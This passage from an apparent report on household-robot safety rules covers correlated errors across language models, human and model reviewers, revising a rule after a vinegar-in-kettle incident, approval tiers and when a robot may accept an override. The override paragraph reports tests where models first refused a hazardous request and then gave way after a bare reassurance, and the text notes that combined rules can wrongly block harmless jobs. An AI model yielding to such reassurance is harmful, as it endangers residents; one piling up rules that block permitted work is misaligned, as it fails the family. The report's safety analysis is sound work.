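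| The robot dusts the great-grandmother's jug carelessly | Every general source | Residents |
| The kettle still contains vinegar | Nearly every source | The robot's record of earlier jobs |

The first three hazards are a good reason to use several sources. The vinegar hazard is closer to a gap the sources share, because most of them describe objects or single jobs, and the danger comes from combining two jobs. Adding another source of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

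Language models in particular share gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

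Using a different model for the second review still helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two different models together found 85 of 150 known errors, while two reviews by the same model found 64. The two different models still missed 65 errors and found fewer than independent reviewers would have. The study covered text checking, so the figures may differ for household hazards.

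People and models seem to complement each other better than models complement other models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models tended to name similar limitations in scientific papers, while experts named different and complementary ones. In *Beyond Words* (2024), a study of risk analysis, human experts were more accurate, but only the models found risks missing from the reference list. A manufacturer with money for one more reviewer should therefore probably hire a person with a different background, such as a childminder or a vet, before adding a third language model.

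Combining sources also combines their mistakes. If each of seven sources contributes rules that wrongly block 5% of harmless jobs, and the mistakes are independent, the combined rules block about 30%. Someone therefore has to remove bad rules as well as add good ones.

### Changing the rules after an incident

Suppose a grandfather takes a sip of tea, spits it out and tells the robot that it tastes of vinegar. The robot can immediately stop using that kettle until someone has rinsed it. With the family's permission, it sends the record of the incident to the manufacturer, where an engineer traces the problem to the earlier descaling job and drafts a rule:

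G(CleanerPutIn(Container) → (¬UsedForFood(Container) W Rinsed(Container)))

The engineer then tests the rule on recordings of ordinary work and finds that it would stop the robot from serving anything from a bowl with dressing in it, because vinegar is on the list of cleaners. The engineer changes the rule so that it applies only when somebody puts the liquid in to clean the container. After checking the new version for conflicts with other rules, the manufacturer tries it on a few robots, sends it to the rest and counts how often it blocks a job.

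Different changes need different people to approve them. A manufacturer might divide the decisions like this:

| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Stop using one kettle until someone rinses it | Nobody beforehand; the robot acts and tells the family |
| Let the robot into the study | The resident who set the restriction |
| Add a rule to every robot | A safety engineer, after replaying it |
| Relax a rule that prevents severe injury | A safety engineer and an independent reviewer |

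An instruction hierarchy could determine which resident has authority in the home, but that isn't enough if the resident doesn't understand the danger. In 74% of the cases in Alt's tests where a model first refused and then gave way, it did so after a simple reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard. Alt wants rules about when a robot may accept an override, for example only after the person has said they know about the particular danger. Under that rule, "It'll be fine" would not be enough to get a robot to put a knife in a toy box, but "I know there's a knife in there, and I'm taking it out now" might be.

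The manufacturer must also decide whether to store the lesson in the robot's memory or train it into a model. Gao and colleagues distinguish updating a robot's memory from using its recorded experience to retrain a model. A memory update can leave the model unchanged, whereas a retrained model needs validation before release. For the vinegar, a written rule is the quicker fix, and an engineer can withdraw it if it causes trouble. Retraining might teach the robot to be careful with many kinds of leftover contents, but it might also change how the robot carries a kettle.

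The rules should be reviewed when the robot or the household changes, as well as after incidents. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that a hazard analysis done at the design stage loses much of its value if the finished system departs from the design. A software update or a new gripper can cause such a departure years after the sale. Changes in the household matter just as much. If the family gets a puppy, for example, someone should check the rules about floors before the robot steps on it.
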